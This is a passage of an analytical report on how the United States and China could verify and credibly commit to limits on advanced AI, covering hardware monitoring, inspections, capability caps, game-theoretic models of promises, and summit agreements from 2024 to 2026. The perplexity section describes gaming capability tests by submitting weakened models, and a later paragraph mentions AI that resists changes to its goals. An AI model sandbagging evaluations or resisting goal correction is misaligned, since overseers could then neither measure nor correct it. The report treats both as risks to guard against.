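The commitments in the first step could come from the AI chips themselves. Some leading chips already offer *confidential computing*, which protects data while the chip is using it and lets the chip attest to the software it ran. In principle this gives the most detailed evidence. But Beijing would have to trust a security feature designed by Nvidia, and Washington would have to trust one designed by Huawei. Neither government could confirm that a finished chip had no back door, because examining its whole structure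 would destroy the chip. New features would also take years to spread through the world's stock of chips.

The commitments could instead come from separate devices on the network cables between chips. The two countries could make these together in an older factory, because the devices don't have to be as advanced as the chips they monitor. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install them in as little as several months of focused work, but say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown. The devices would monitor only the data that passed through them, so inspectors would have to make sure that no other cables existed.

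If this scheme worked perfectly, it would remove the trade-off between transparency and security. In practice, the neutral data centre would briefly hold the most valuable models in the world, and each government would have to believe that the other could not steal them. That requires much less trust than a promise about superintelligence, but it is still unproven that the data centre could keep out two of the best intelligence services in the world.

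### Inspectors and insiders

Human inspectors can do some of the checking with existing methods, such as searching for undeclared equipment, making surprise visits and installing tamper-proof cameras. They are especially useful if the agreement requires a state to switch chips off. It is much easier to verify that a machine is idle than that its computation is lawful, because inspectors can't tell much about a running model by looking at the racks.

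To learn what employees know, Baker and colleagues suggest interviews, protected channels for whistleblowers and ordinary spying. If each of 200 people on a secret project had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. Both figures could be far too high, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Automation also weakens this method, because a project that uses AI to do its research needs fewer people.

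Harack and colleagues judged what states could verify in 2025 and what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years' work |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
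| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The optimistic entry for data centres depends on governments paying for the work and installing the equipment. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described important parts of the system as unfinished, and they did not explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The last row matters most for a promise not to weaponise AI. Armed forces will not want foreign devices inside their drones, and drones, unlike data centres, move around. So the two governments could more plausibly verify limits on how they build powerful models than limits on how their armed forces use them.

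### Limiting capability directly

Limits on computing power become less useful as algorithms improve. An agreement could instead limit models' abilities directly, if the parties could agree on how to measure them. One possible measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each word (or fragment of a word) that actually came next. Then

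perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gave each one a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is attractive for an agreement because it is a single number that changes smoothly as models improve, and a tester can measure it before anyone releases the model.

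A model could become more useful in war without getting better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. This is probably the most damaging objection to using a perplexity limit to support a promise not to weaponise AI. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and this could make a model much better at finding software flaws without changing its perplexity. A limit on perplexity would encourage developers to rely on reinforcement learning more.

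The measure would also be easy to game. Developers usually want high scores, but here they would want to look less capable. A developer could submit a weakened copy of its model, or train the model to predict certain kinds of text badly without making it worse at anything else. Secret test passages and the commitments described above would make both tricks harder.

The United States and China would have to agree on the test passages and on how much of the text should be in each language. Perplexity might still work as one warning sign among several, but a treaty that relied on it alone would leave the most useful military skills unrestricted.

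### A bargain that needs no trust

A state that catches its rival cheating still needs a way to punish the rival. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an agreement with a built-in punishment. The follower gives up the race for a powerful technology, and in return the leader keeps sharing its less advanced discoveries. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

Each state begins with a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader has more. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce one new discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both countries. Any discovery might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race and brings lasting gains to the winner and lasting losses to the loser. Neither side knows in advance which discovery will be the transformative one.

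Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so its lead stays the same. The follower gets tested technology without paying for research, and both countries suffer fewer accidents. The leader can be sure of reaching the breakthrough first.

The leader keeps sharing because the follower stays close enough for its threat to start racing again to be credible. Payments alone would often fail. If the leader paid the follower to stay out but shared nothing, its lead would grow until it no longer feared a race and could stop paying. The follower would foresee this and start racing before that point. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying even earlier, and the deal could unravel back to the first payment. Stafford and Trager find that this happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is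 far away. In other cases payments work, sometimes when sharing does not.

The agreement can survive poor monitoring. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret but in some cases still prefers not to, because research is expensive and an accident could expose it. In another version, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals. That deal can collapse through bad luck, since the follower can't tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

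### The right distance between leader and follower

Both sides want the deal only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If the follower is too close, it would rather try to overtake. If it is too far behind, the leader has little to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries. In one worked example, the agreement holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. The follower breaks it when the gap is one, and the leader breaks it when the gap is three or more.

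This narrow window appears when ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable, discoveries come fairly often, each has only a small chance of being the breakthrough, and the stakes of the breakthrough are high. High stakes help because they make the leader willing to share even when it is some way ahead. In the worked example, reducing the harm to the loser from 4 to 1 leaves no gap at which both sides cooperate. When ordinary advances are worth little, a large enough gap always prevents a race because the follower either accepts a deal or gives up, but no gap prevents a race when those advances are worth too much.

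In the example, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 per cent of periods, and one discovery in ten is the breakthrough. A lead of two discoveries therefore represents about five periods of work, and the breakthrough is about 25 periods away. As a rough conversion, if that lead corresponds to a six-month American lead in models, both governments would expect the breakthrough in roughly two and a half years. The example also assumes that they value a benefit a year from now at about 60 per cent of the same benefit today, which may overstate how impatient either is.

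The gap between the two countries' AI models could be about right for an agreement, but the other conditions look much worse. In the theoretical model, both states would make discoveries at the same rate if they raced, but the United States has far more computing power. Washington may therefore see China as further behind than a six-month gap suggests, and think a race is worth the risk. Ordinary AI progress is already very valuable to both economies, which increases each side's temptation to defect. Washington has also been trying to stop Chinese companies from learning from American AI models, which is nearly the opposite of the proposed bargain. The two countries probably do not meet the conditions for a general agreement now. They might meet them in a narrower field, where the country that is behind could give up one dangerous line of research and still develop the rest of its AI industry.

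Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade rejected the original American and Soviet draft, which offered them much less. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Security guarantees from allies also explain part of this restraint, and some studies find that civilian assistance made recipients more likely to seek a bomb. The example fits AI less well, because a reactor is easier to separate from a warhead than an ordinary model is from a more powerful one.

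For the commitment problem, the model's most important limitation is how it treats the end of the race. The follower can punish the leader only by resuming the race, which is impossible once the leader has the breakthrough. The model assigns the loser a fixed loss and leaves out the possibility that the winner could later choose to impose a larger one. China might accept the bargain if it expected its nuclear weapons to keep that loss bearable, but if it expected to lose its second-strike capability, years of shared technology would do little to make up for that.

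### Hardware that keeps the two sides level

An agreement could instead try to prevent either country from gaining such a lead. Patell and Guest mention a deliberate balance of AI capabilities as an alternative to restraint. Neither state would then need to promise not to exploit its dominance, because neither would be dominant. Researchers including Onni Aarne and James Petrie have proposed *hardware-enabled guarantees*, in which a secure device in or beside each AI chip would block work that broke the agreed rules.

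Several controls could help maintain a balance between the two countries. Slower connections between chips would make it harder to combine them for one enormous training run. Chips could also require licences that expire, so that they would stop working unless their owners renewed the licences. An agreement could cap the computing power each country may use for one model, and require digital signatures from both governments to raise the cap. A promise to stay under the cap would then be credible because breaking it would be difficult, even if one government later wanted to.

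Even an imperfect cap could help if it slowed the shift in power, because the two countries would then have more time to bargain.

The same controls could be used as weapons. If Washington could cancel the licences of Chinese chips, Beijing would fear that it might do so during a crisis over Taiwan. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that neither government could switch off the other's chips alone. But then a government that cheated could block enforcement against itself, unless a third party that both sides trusted had the deciding vote.

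Each country would also physically possess its own chips, so it could break open the secure devices or use older chips that never had them. Tamper-proofing might therefore delay tampering and give warning of it rather than prevent it permanently. If it took a year to get the chips working again, the other country would have a year to respond, which could be enough to remove the incentive to tamper.

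The hardest part to negotiate would be what counts as balanced limits on computing power. Equal limits would require the United States to give up most of its advantage before it knew whether the system worked. Limits in proportion to present capacity would require China to agree to stay behind. Even with equal computing power, a better algorithm could put one country ahead without breaking any rule that the hardware enforced.

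## How a state could make its restraint believable

If limits on computing power failed to keep the two countries level, the one left behind would depend on the leader's promise not to threaten its survival. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise credible when the gain from breaking it might far exceed any penalty and American intentions might change.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can *tie hands* by arranging to suffer later for breaking a commitment, for instance by making it so publicly that voters would punish a retreat. A leader can also *sink costs* by spending money now, for instance by mobilising troops. Patell and Guest adapt these ideas to promises of restraint, where tying hands can work but sinking costs cannot.

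### A game of promises and penalties

In their game, one state is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage unless its rival starts a war first. If the United States is the leader and China the rival, the game has four steps:

1. The United States is either restrained, in which case it would gain nothing by trampling China, or aggressive, in which case it would gain V. It knows which it is, but China does not.
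2. The United States can promise restraint and attach a penalty, m, which it will pay only if it breaks the promise.
3. China sees the promise and the penalty, and decides whether to start a preventive war that would cost each country c.
4. If there is no war, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

| Outcome | Restrained United States | Aggressive United States | China |
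|---|---|---|---|
| China starts a war | −c | −c | −c |
| The United States breaks its promise | −m | V − m | A loss greater than c |
| The United States keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose V is 10 and c is 3. With a penalty of 8, an aggressive government would still gain 2 by breaking its promise. It would therefore promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and then use it. A restrained government would make the same promise, so China would learn nothing from the promise.

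With a penalty of 10 or more, an aggressive government has nothing to gain by breaking its word. Both types make the promise and keep it, which game theorists call a *pooling equilibrium*. China still can't tell which type it faces, but it can rely on the promise either way.

With these payoffs, a promise cannot reveal the government's type, because an aggressive government can always avoid a war by making the promise, and then do no worse than 0 by keeping it. Patell and Guest find that the types can separate if an aggressive government also expects to lose r by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that China would catch up and become a threat. The types separate if m is at least V + c, which is 13 here, and r is at least c. The second condition means that the aggressive government would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused.

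| Penalty | Aggressive government with no fear of being overtaken (r = 0) | Aggressive government that fears being overtaken (r = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Promises, then breaks its word | Promises, then breaks its word |
| 12 | Promises and keeps its word | Promises, then breaks its word |
| 14 | Promises and keeps its word | Refuses to promise |

A penalty of 12 is therefore enough to deter one aggressive government from promising restraint, and too small to deter another that wants dominance just as much but is more afraid of losing its lead. Separation also doesn't prevent every war, because when the fearful government refuses to promise, China learns that it is aggressive and attacks. The restrained government is safe because it can accept a penalty of 14 that it never expects to incur.

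### Why spending money now proves nothing

Suppose the United States instead spends a large, unrecoverable sum on a gesture of goodwill, such as an international research centre. A restrained government would spend up to 3, because it would avoid losing 3 in a war. An aggressive government would spend up to 13, because it would avoid the same loss and also gain 10 from trampling China later. An aggressive government would therefore gain more than a restrained one from spending any sum that the restrained one would accept.

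Sinking costs can work better for threats than for promises of restraint. A country that cares more about a dispute will often spend more on it, so its spending can show a rival how much it cares. But when governments promise restraint, China should fear the one willing to spend the most. Patell and Guest reach the same result for costs that continue whatever the government does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.

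A deposit that the United States recovers only if it keeps its promise, by contrast, reduces what the government gains by breaking its word. In the example, the deposit works if it is worth at least 10. In the model, it is riskier than a simple penalty because the United States also loses it if China attacks anyway. The United States would therefore want to be fairly confident that the deposit would reassure China before paying it.

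### When intentions change

In the example so far, the American government's type has not changed. Suppose instead that China is certain the present government is restrained but thinks that government might become aggressive before it gains its advantage. If China would lose 30 by being trampled and 3 by going to war, it should attack if the chance of this change is above 10 per cent. An American president can serve only two four-year terms, so a promise made well before the decisive moment would probably have to bind a successor.

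A large enough penalty would deter even a government that turned aggressive after making the promise, although Patell and Guest's calculation assumes that such a government would break it. With V at 10 and no fear of being overtaken, a penalty of 12 deters a government whether it was aggressive from the start or became so later. The penalty fails only if the new government wants dominance more than the old one expected, say with a V of 15, or is much more afraid of losing its lead. Penalties therefore protect against a change of intentions much better than evidence of good character does. Patell and Guest also suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, but that record is little evidence of how their successors will behave.

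A successor might also abolish the penalty before breaking the promise. The practical measures differ largely in how hard they make this.

### Pledges, laws and instructions to AI

The simplest measure is a public pledge that the United States will never use advanced AI to threaten another country's survival. Breaking it would damage the president's reputation at home and the country's reputation abroad. These *audience costs* might be small, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States benefits, and other governments could do little to punish a country beyond their reach. Patell and Guest think some audience costs would remain, since Americans might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one, but that these probably wouldn't make the pledge credible on their own. Regular diplomacy would help a little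 more, because repeating the pledge would give China new evidence of American intentions and a chance to say whether it was convinced.

The government could also ask developers to write respect for sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. But developers can't yet guarantee that a model will follow such a rule, and retraining can easily remove it. A model that refused to design weapons might still help with civilian research that engineers later used for weapons, or help build a successor without the rule. Developers might try to make each model pass the rule on to its successor, but an AI that resists changes to its goals would be more dangerous if those goals turned out to be wrong.

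Congress could pass a law making it harder for a president to order a first strike. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking for its approval. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" of the kind that the president must end after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The Trump administration argued that it did not need approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran. A new law might have similar gaps. A 2014 bill would have covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by software or autonomous weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Presidents can also limit what they tell Congress about covert action, sometimes for long periods. Even a law without these gaps would not prevent a first strike if Congress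 also wanted to exploit an American advantage in AI.

New weapons designed with AI would probably begin in Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can exempt some of these programmes from normal reporting, so only a handful of members of Congress learn about them. Patell and Guest suggest ending these exemptions for AI-derived weapons and announcing that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression. But members of Congress couldn't share what they learned with China, so China would have to trust them to object. New rules for secret AI weapons might also convince China that the United States was close to having some.

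### Hostages, locks and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest's more speculative measures would be harder for a later government to undo. For example, the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The chips could stay at risk for as long as they were useful, whereas a patient government could recover an ordinary deposit and then attack.

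The less likely the host is to impose the penalty, the more the chips must be worth. If V is 10 and there is an even chance that the host would act, the chips would have to be worth 20. The United States might threaten the host, or attack it at the same time as its main target, so the host would have to be ready to destroy the chips within minutes. AI-driven growth could also make the chips easy to replace. Patell and Guest very tentatively suggest depositing prized historical artefacts, because AI could not make more of them.

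The United States could instead build *active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Nuclear weapons have electronic locks that stop unauthorised people from using them, but these don't constrain the government that holds the codes. An active shield would need software that could recognise an attack and that neither side could fool. The United States might feed it false evidence of an attack to unlock it, while China might hide a real attack and leave the United States defenceless. The scheme would also fail if the United States kept enough ordinary weapons to overpower China without the shields.

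A weapon that switches itself off when it enters foreign airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its own location. But a nuclear missile with this restriction could not retaliate against China either. The idea suits drones and other weapons that the United States does not rely on for nuclear deterrence.

The last of these proposals is an automatic penalty, such as a device that cuts the power to important military data centres if the United States launches a first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but China and Russia refused to recognise the result, so the penalty still depended on other states to enforce it. A device inside the United States would not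 depend on other states in this way, but somebody could forge the evidence of a strike, or the government could quietly build new data centres without the device. Leaders could also escape the penalty if they were able to override the device, but without an override, a false alarm might cripple their defences.

Governments may not accept such limits. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states seldom tie their hands, because they want to stay free to avoid the wrong war. His argument mainly concerns promises to fight, such as alliances, whereas a promise of restraint can't draw a country into a war. But leaders who value flexibility would also dislike weapons that might not fire when ordered. Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to the more speculative measures today.

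### When partial reassurance is enough

In the game, China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. If China doubts this, American measures need only reduce the overall danger enough to make attacking a bad choice for China.

With the earlier losses, and assuming that an attack would certainly work, China attacks if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the United States will gain the advantage and exploit it. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that the United States will gain the advantage and a 30 per cent chance that it would then exploit it. The overall risk is 15 per cent, so China attacks. If American measures reduce the 30 per cent to 18, the overall risk falls to 9 per cent and China waits, even though it still sees an 18 per cent chance that a dominant United States would exploit its advantage. If China were certain that the United States would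 gain the advantage, the overall risk would be 18 per cent and China would attack despite the measures.

Uncertainty about American motives also makes small penalties more useful. In the original game, a penalty of 6 achieves nothing because V is exactly 10. But if China thinks an aggressive government's gain is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10, a penalty of 6 would deter 60 per cent of aggressive governments. In the last example, this would cut the chance of exploitation from 30 to 12 per cent and the overall risk to 6 per cent.

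The measures may not have to last forever. If China expects to catch up or find some other defence within ten years, the promise only has to hold for that long.

Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several measures, since each is probably inadequate alone. A combination achieves more if its parts are unlikely to fail together. A president who could ignore Congress could probably also rewrite the rules for secret programmes and order changes to the government's AI models. But chips in another country would still be at risk. A few measures with different weaknesses could therefore reassure China more than a long list that one determined president could cancel.

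### How China could bind itself

Patell and Guest consider only American promises and leave those of other countries to later research. If China took the lead, Washington would have the same fears, and some of the proposed measures would work less well in China, where the Communist Party controls the government, courts and legislature. The Party could order every Chinese developer to add a rule about sovereignty, then order its removal just as quickly. The National People's Congress is not an independent check on Xi Jinping's decisions about war.

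Chinese leaders may still be able to make binding commitments, because an autocrat who doesn't fear voters may fear colleagues. Other Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, for example. Audience costs require a group that is able and willing to punish the leader, and a foreign government that can see this. Single-party states often meet these conditions. In military disputes between 1946 and 1999, the estimated chance that a threatened country would respond with military action was about 27 per cent whether the threat came from a stable democracy or a single-party state. It was 48 per cent when the threat came from a personalist dictatorship, in which one leader controls the security services and decides who gets high office. These estimates, which account for differences such as relative military strength, suggest that foreign governments take threats from single-party states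 as seriously as those from democracies.

A party rules China, but Xi has made its politics more personal. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) describes how he has concentrated power and tightened his control of the armed forces. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson 2025) lists widespread removals of Chinese generals and admirals among the Pentagon report's main revelations. Officials who depend on Xi for their careers are less able to punish him for breaking a promise. The evidence about disputes also concerns threats rather than promises. Party leaders who would punish a humiliating retreat might applaud a leader who broke a promise to the United States and won.

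Xi has no term limit, so he might still be in power when the time came to keep a promise. A change of government is therefore less of a worry than in Washington. But a change in Xi's thinking would matter more, and nobody outside the leadership can predict when he will leave office or who will succeed him.

Measures that put something outside the Party's control would be more convincing. China is unlikely to agree to keep chips abroad, because it has far fewer than the United States. It already holds much of its foreign currency reserves, worth more than $3 trillion, in assets that Western governments could freeze, as they froze about $300 billion of Russia's in 2022. The risk of losing these assets gives China a real reason to keep its promises, but the loss might matter little if AI had made the country vastly richer, and Washington could also use the threat to extort concessions. Chinese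 companies could also publish their models for anyone to download, as they often do for commercial reasons. China can't take back a model after its rivals have copied it, so publication limits the lead it could gain, but this wouldn't work if China kept its best models secret.

### The precedent of no first use

China's promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons is a long-running example of a pledge of restraint, dating from its first nuclear test in 1964. *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee in October 2026 that this policy had not changed and would not change. Li also said that openness about intentions and policy matters most at present, and described the pledge as the most meaningful form of such openness.

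American officials pay more attention to what China's weapons could do than to its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Cheng cites Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2024. Admiral Charles Richard, then commander of American nuclear forces, said in 2021 that he could "drive a truck through" the no-first-use policy. The Nation Thailand's *China's expanding nuclear arsenal* reports the Pentagon's view that China would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, writes that China restated the pledge in a November 2025 policy paper, a few weeks before the Pentagon reported that China had put missiles in about 100 new silos.

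Cheng looked for signs that China was abandoning its no-first-use policy. China has placed a few warheads on missiles, about 24 by one estimate, and keeps some units at higher readiness. But its known exercises assume that an enemy has used nuclear weapons first, and recent policy papers repeat the pledge. A 2013 paper left it out, which caused alarm, but the policy did not change. Cheng concludes that China still appears to follow the policy, but might abandon it if the regime's survival were at stake. A larger and faster force is consistent with the policy, because China also needs such a force to be sure of retaliating.

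The most convincing part of China's restraint used to be its practice of storing warheads away from missiles. Putting them together takes time, and other countries might notice, so the practice gave some reassurance that did not depend on China's word. China now has reason to give up part of this practice to respond faster, and that reason would become stronger if American AI got better at finding Chinese missiles. China's efforts to protect its second strike would then make its promise of restraint less believable, even if its intentions stayed the same.

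China has kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first for more than sixty years, yet many American officials still doubt it. Beijing would have at least as much reason to doubt a new American promise about AI. China would be most tempted to break its promise if it were losing a war, whereas the United States would be most tempted to break its own when it was winning.

### Mazarr's exchange of promises

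Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The promise in Patell and Guest's game covers a different danger, that the leader will exploit its lead. The two promises could support each other. China has less reason to attack American data centres if it expects to survive an American lead, and the United States has less reason to seek complete dominance if it expects China to leave those data centres alone.

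Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. The promises would be a starting point for other steps, such as sharing information about AI policy and working together to stop terrorists from making biological weapons. The United States would also use its new AI capabilities with restraint. Mazarr combines these measures with better intelligence about rivals' progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and protection for data centres and the rest of society. He calls the strategy *Resilient Equilibrium* and regards protection as its most important part, which makes it similar to Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout.

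The proposal depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. An AI system might transform programming years before it transformed biology, for example. If so, no single breakthrough would give one country complete dominance. Mazarr thinks most Chinese experts currently see the competition this way.

If Mazarr is right that there is no single decisive threshold, a promise not to attack is fairly easy to keep, because neither country ever has to strike or lose everything. If there is such a threshold, the promise is likely to be broken when it is most needed. A Chinese government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent within months, for example, would gain little by keeping a promise not to sabotage American data centres. Mazarr recognises that a decisive threshold would change his conclusions, and relies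 on the strategy's other parts to deal with it.

Some of those parts might also weaken the reassurance. Better intelligence about Chinese AI projects would make the projects easier to attack, just as intrusive inspections would. Staying level with China would reassure both sides, since, as IAPS notes, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power if its AI remains nearly as good as America's. But the United States is ahead, and Mazarr asks it only to avoid falling behind, which would allow it to keep its lead.

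### Whether restraint gives away too much

Patell and Guest say restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because a preventive war with China would be terrible even if the United States won. This is their reply to Americans who would object to giving up an advantage to comfort a rival. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war.

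How persuasive this is depends on what the government wants and how likely it thinks a war is. A restrained government gives up nothing it values by binding itself. An aggressive government that makes no promise gains 10 if China does nothing and loses 3 if China attacks. If a binding promise would remove the risk of attack, the aggressive government should make one only if that risk is above 77 per cent. If it would instead lose 100 in a war, as it well might in a nuclear one, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. So even a government that wants to dominate China could have good reason to bind itself if it took the danger of nuclear war seriously.

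Another reply is that the ability to destroy China may not be worth much to the United States. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* uses "restraint" more broadly, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments. It argues that nuclear deterrence already keeps the United States secure and that a gap in AI matters only if it is large enough to threaten that security. On this view, the United States could promise not to threaten China's survival and still enjoy most of the benefits of leading in AI.

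A more serious worry is that once the United States had shown that it could bind itself, China might demand further commitments over Taiwan or trade, and threaten to attack if it didn't get them. Patell and Guest want any commitment to cover only reasonable demands such as respect for sovereignty, but they leave open how to enforce that limit.

The limit also leaves much of Fearon's original problem unsolved, because the United States could keep its promise and still use its lead to take a far larger share of whatever the two countries dispute. A promise of restraint would remove China's strongest reason for a preventive war. To prevent a smaller conflict, however, the United States might also have to promise not to press its advantage in ordinary bargaining, and that promise would be much harder to define and enforce.

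## What Washington and Beijing have promised so far

Neither government has made the promise that Patell and Guest recommend, never to use advanced AI to threaten the other's survival. Between November 2024 and November 2026, the two governments made several smaller promises, mostly about keeping people in charge of military decisions and talking to each other when something goes wrong.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

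In November 2024, President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima at a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also agreed that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly, but did not say what that would rule out.

The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is easy to keep, because leaders normally have little reason to break it. A president who let software decide whether to start a nuclear war would give up the office's most dangerous power and risk a catastrophe over a programming error. Each country therefore gains from keeping the promise even if the other breaks it. But the promise still allows AI to pick out targets, warn of an attack and recommend a response to a leader who has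 ten minutes to decide, and a leader who always followed the recommendation would be in control only in name.

The promise would be hardest to keep if AI began to threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that expected to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war might want a system that could retaliate without them, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter. Other countries might never find out that it had such a system. Biden also had only two months left in office when he made the promise, and no treaty or law obliged his successor to keep it.

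### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before Biden left office. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University.

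Officials discussed AI that September during a round of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had expected trade negotiators to play a larger part, because they already met often, and the talks to lean towards export controls and the governance of AI models. Having trade negotiators discuss AI could make it easier to exchange chips for promises, although they have no command over weapons.

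The defence ministries seem to have had less contact. When Trump visited Beijing in May, Pete Hegseth became the first US defence secretary to accompany a president to China. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* found no sign that he met separately with the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun.

Xi came to Washington in late September. On the morning of the main talks, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's public position was different. Xinhua reported that he wanted the two countries to prevent the misuse of AI together and keep the technology under human control. He also said they should build on their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, probably a criticism of American export controls.

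The summit produced three promises about communication. The White House published two in a fact sheet, which Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. One set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and the other set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". According to China's Foreign Ministry, the third is an agreement to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details.

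"Super intelligence" (SI) is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not just for AI far beyond human ability. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers only to AI. The difference hardly matters for talks but could matter a great deal for a rule. For example, if an American drone's targeting software killed Chinese sailors, the governments might disagree about whether this was an "SI incident".

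### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had made a promise about military AI. He described it once as "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and once as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both quotations come from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

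The first version would cover a drone's choice of which truck to attack, while the second would allow a general to order an operation and then leave ten thousand drones to choose their own targets.

Neither version appears in Xinhua's accounts. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and should keep AI under human control. This was a proposal rather than an agreement, and he had said much the same in September. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. The report lists one agreement, to draw up an action plan for what the two governments call "constructive strategic stability", but doesn't mention AI in war.

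China may have made the promise privately, or Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as a specific agreement about war. If Beijing itself never states the promise, it can abandon it without publicly breaking its word.

Trump gave NBC a third account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he said the leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations to suppress superintelligence.

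It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue planned for November. Yonhap thought the deadline referred to the leaders' summit in Shenzhen, where AI was one of the topics discussed. Xinhua mentioned no separate session in either of its reports on the summit. If the leaders' discussion was the November round, the dialogue has so far consisted of that discussion and one session held during trade talks.

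Trump and Xi also issued a "peace declaration" in Shenzhen with Vladimir Putin. The three reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin as saying that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. Even so, the declaration is a small change for China, which has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'.

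### What the promises would prevent

| Promise | Does it forbid using AI against the other side? | Could the other side see a breach? | Likely cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | No | Probably not before a launch | Damaged reputation |
| Regular dialogue on AI | No | Yes, if meetings stop | Very small |
| Channel for AI incidents | No | Only if it discovers an incident that the other side hid | Small, unless the incident is serious |
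| Memorandum on military crises | No | Yes, if nobody answers | Small in peacetime, possibly very large in a crisis |
| Humans take part in military decisions | No | Rarely | Damaged reputation, if China confirms the promise |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Nobody has defined them | No | None |

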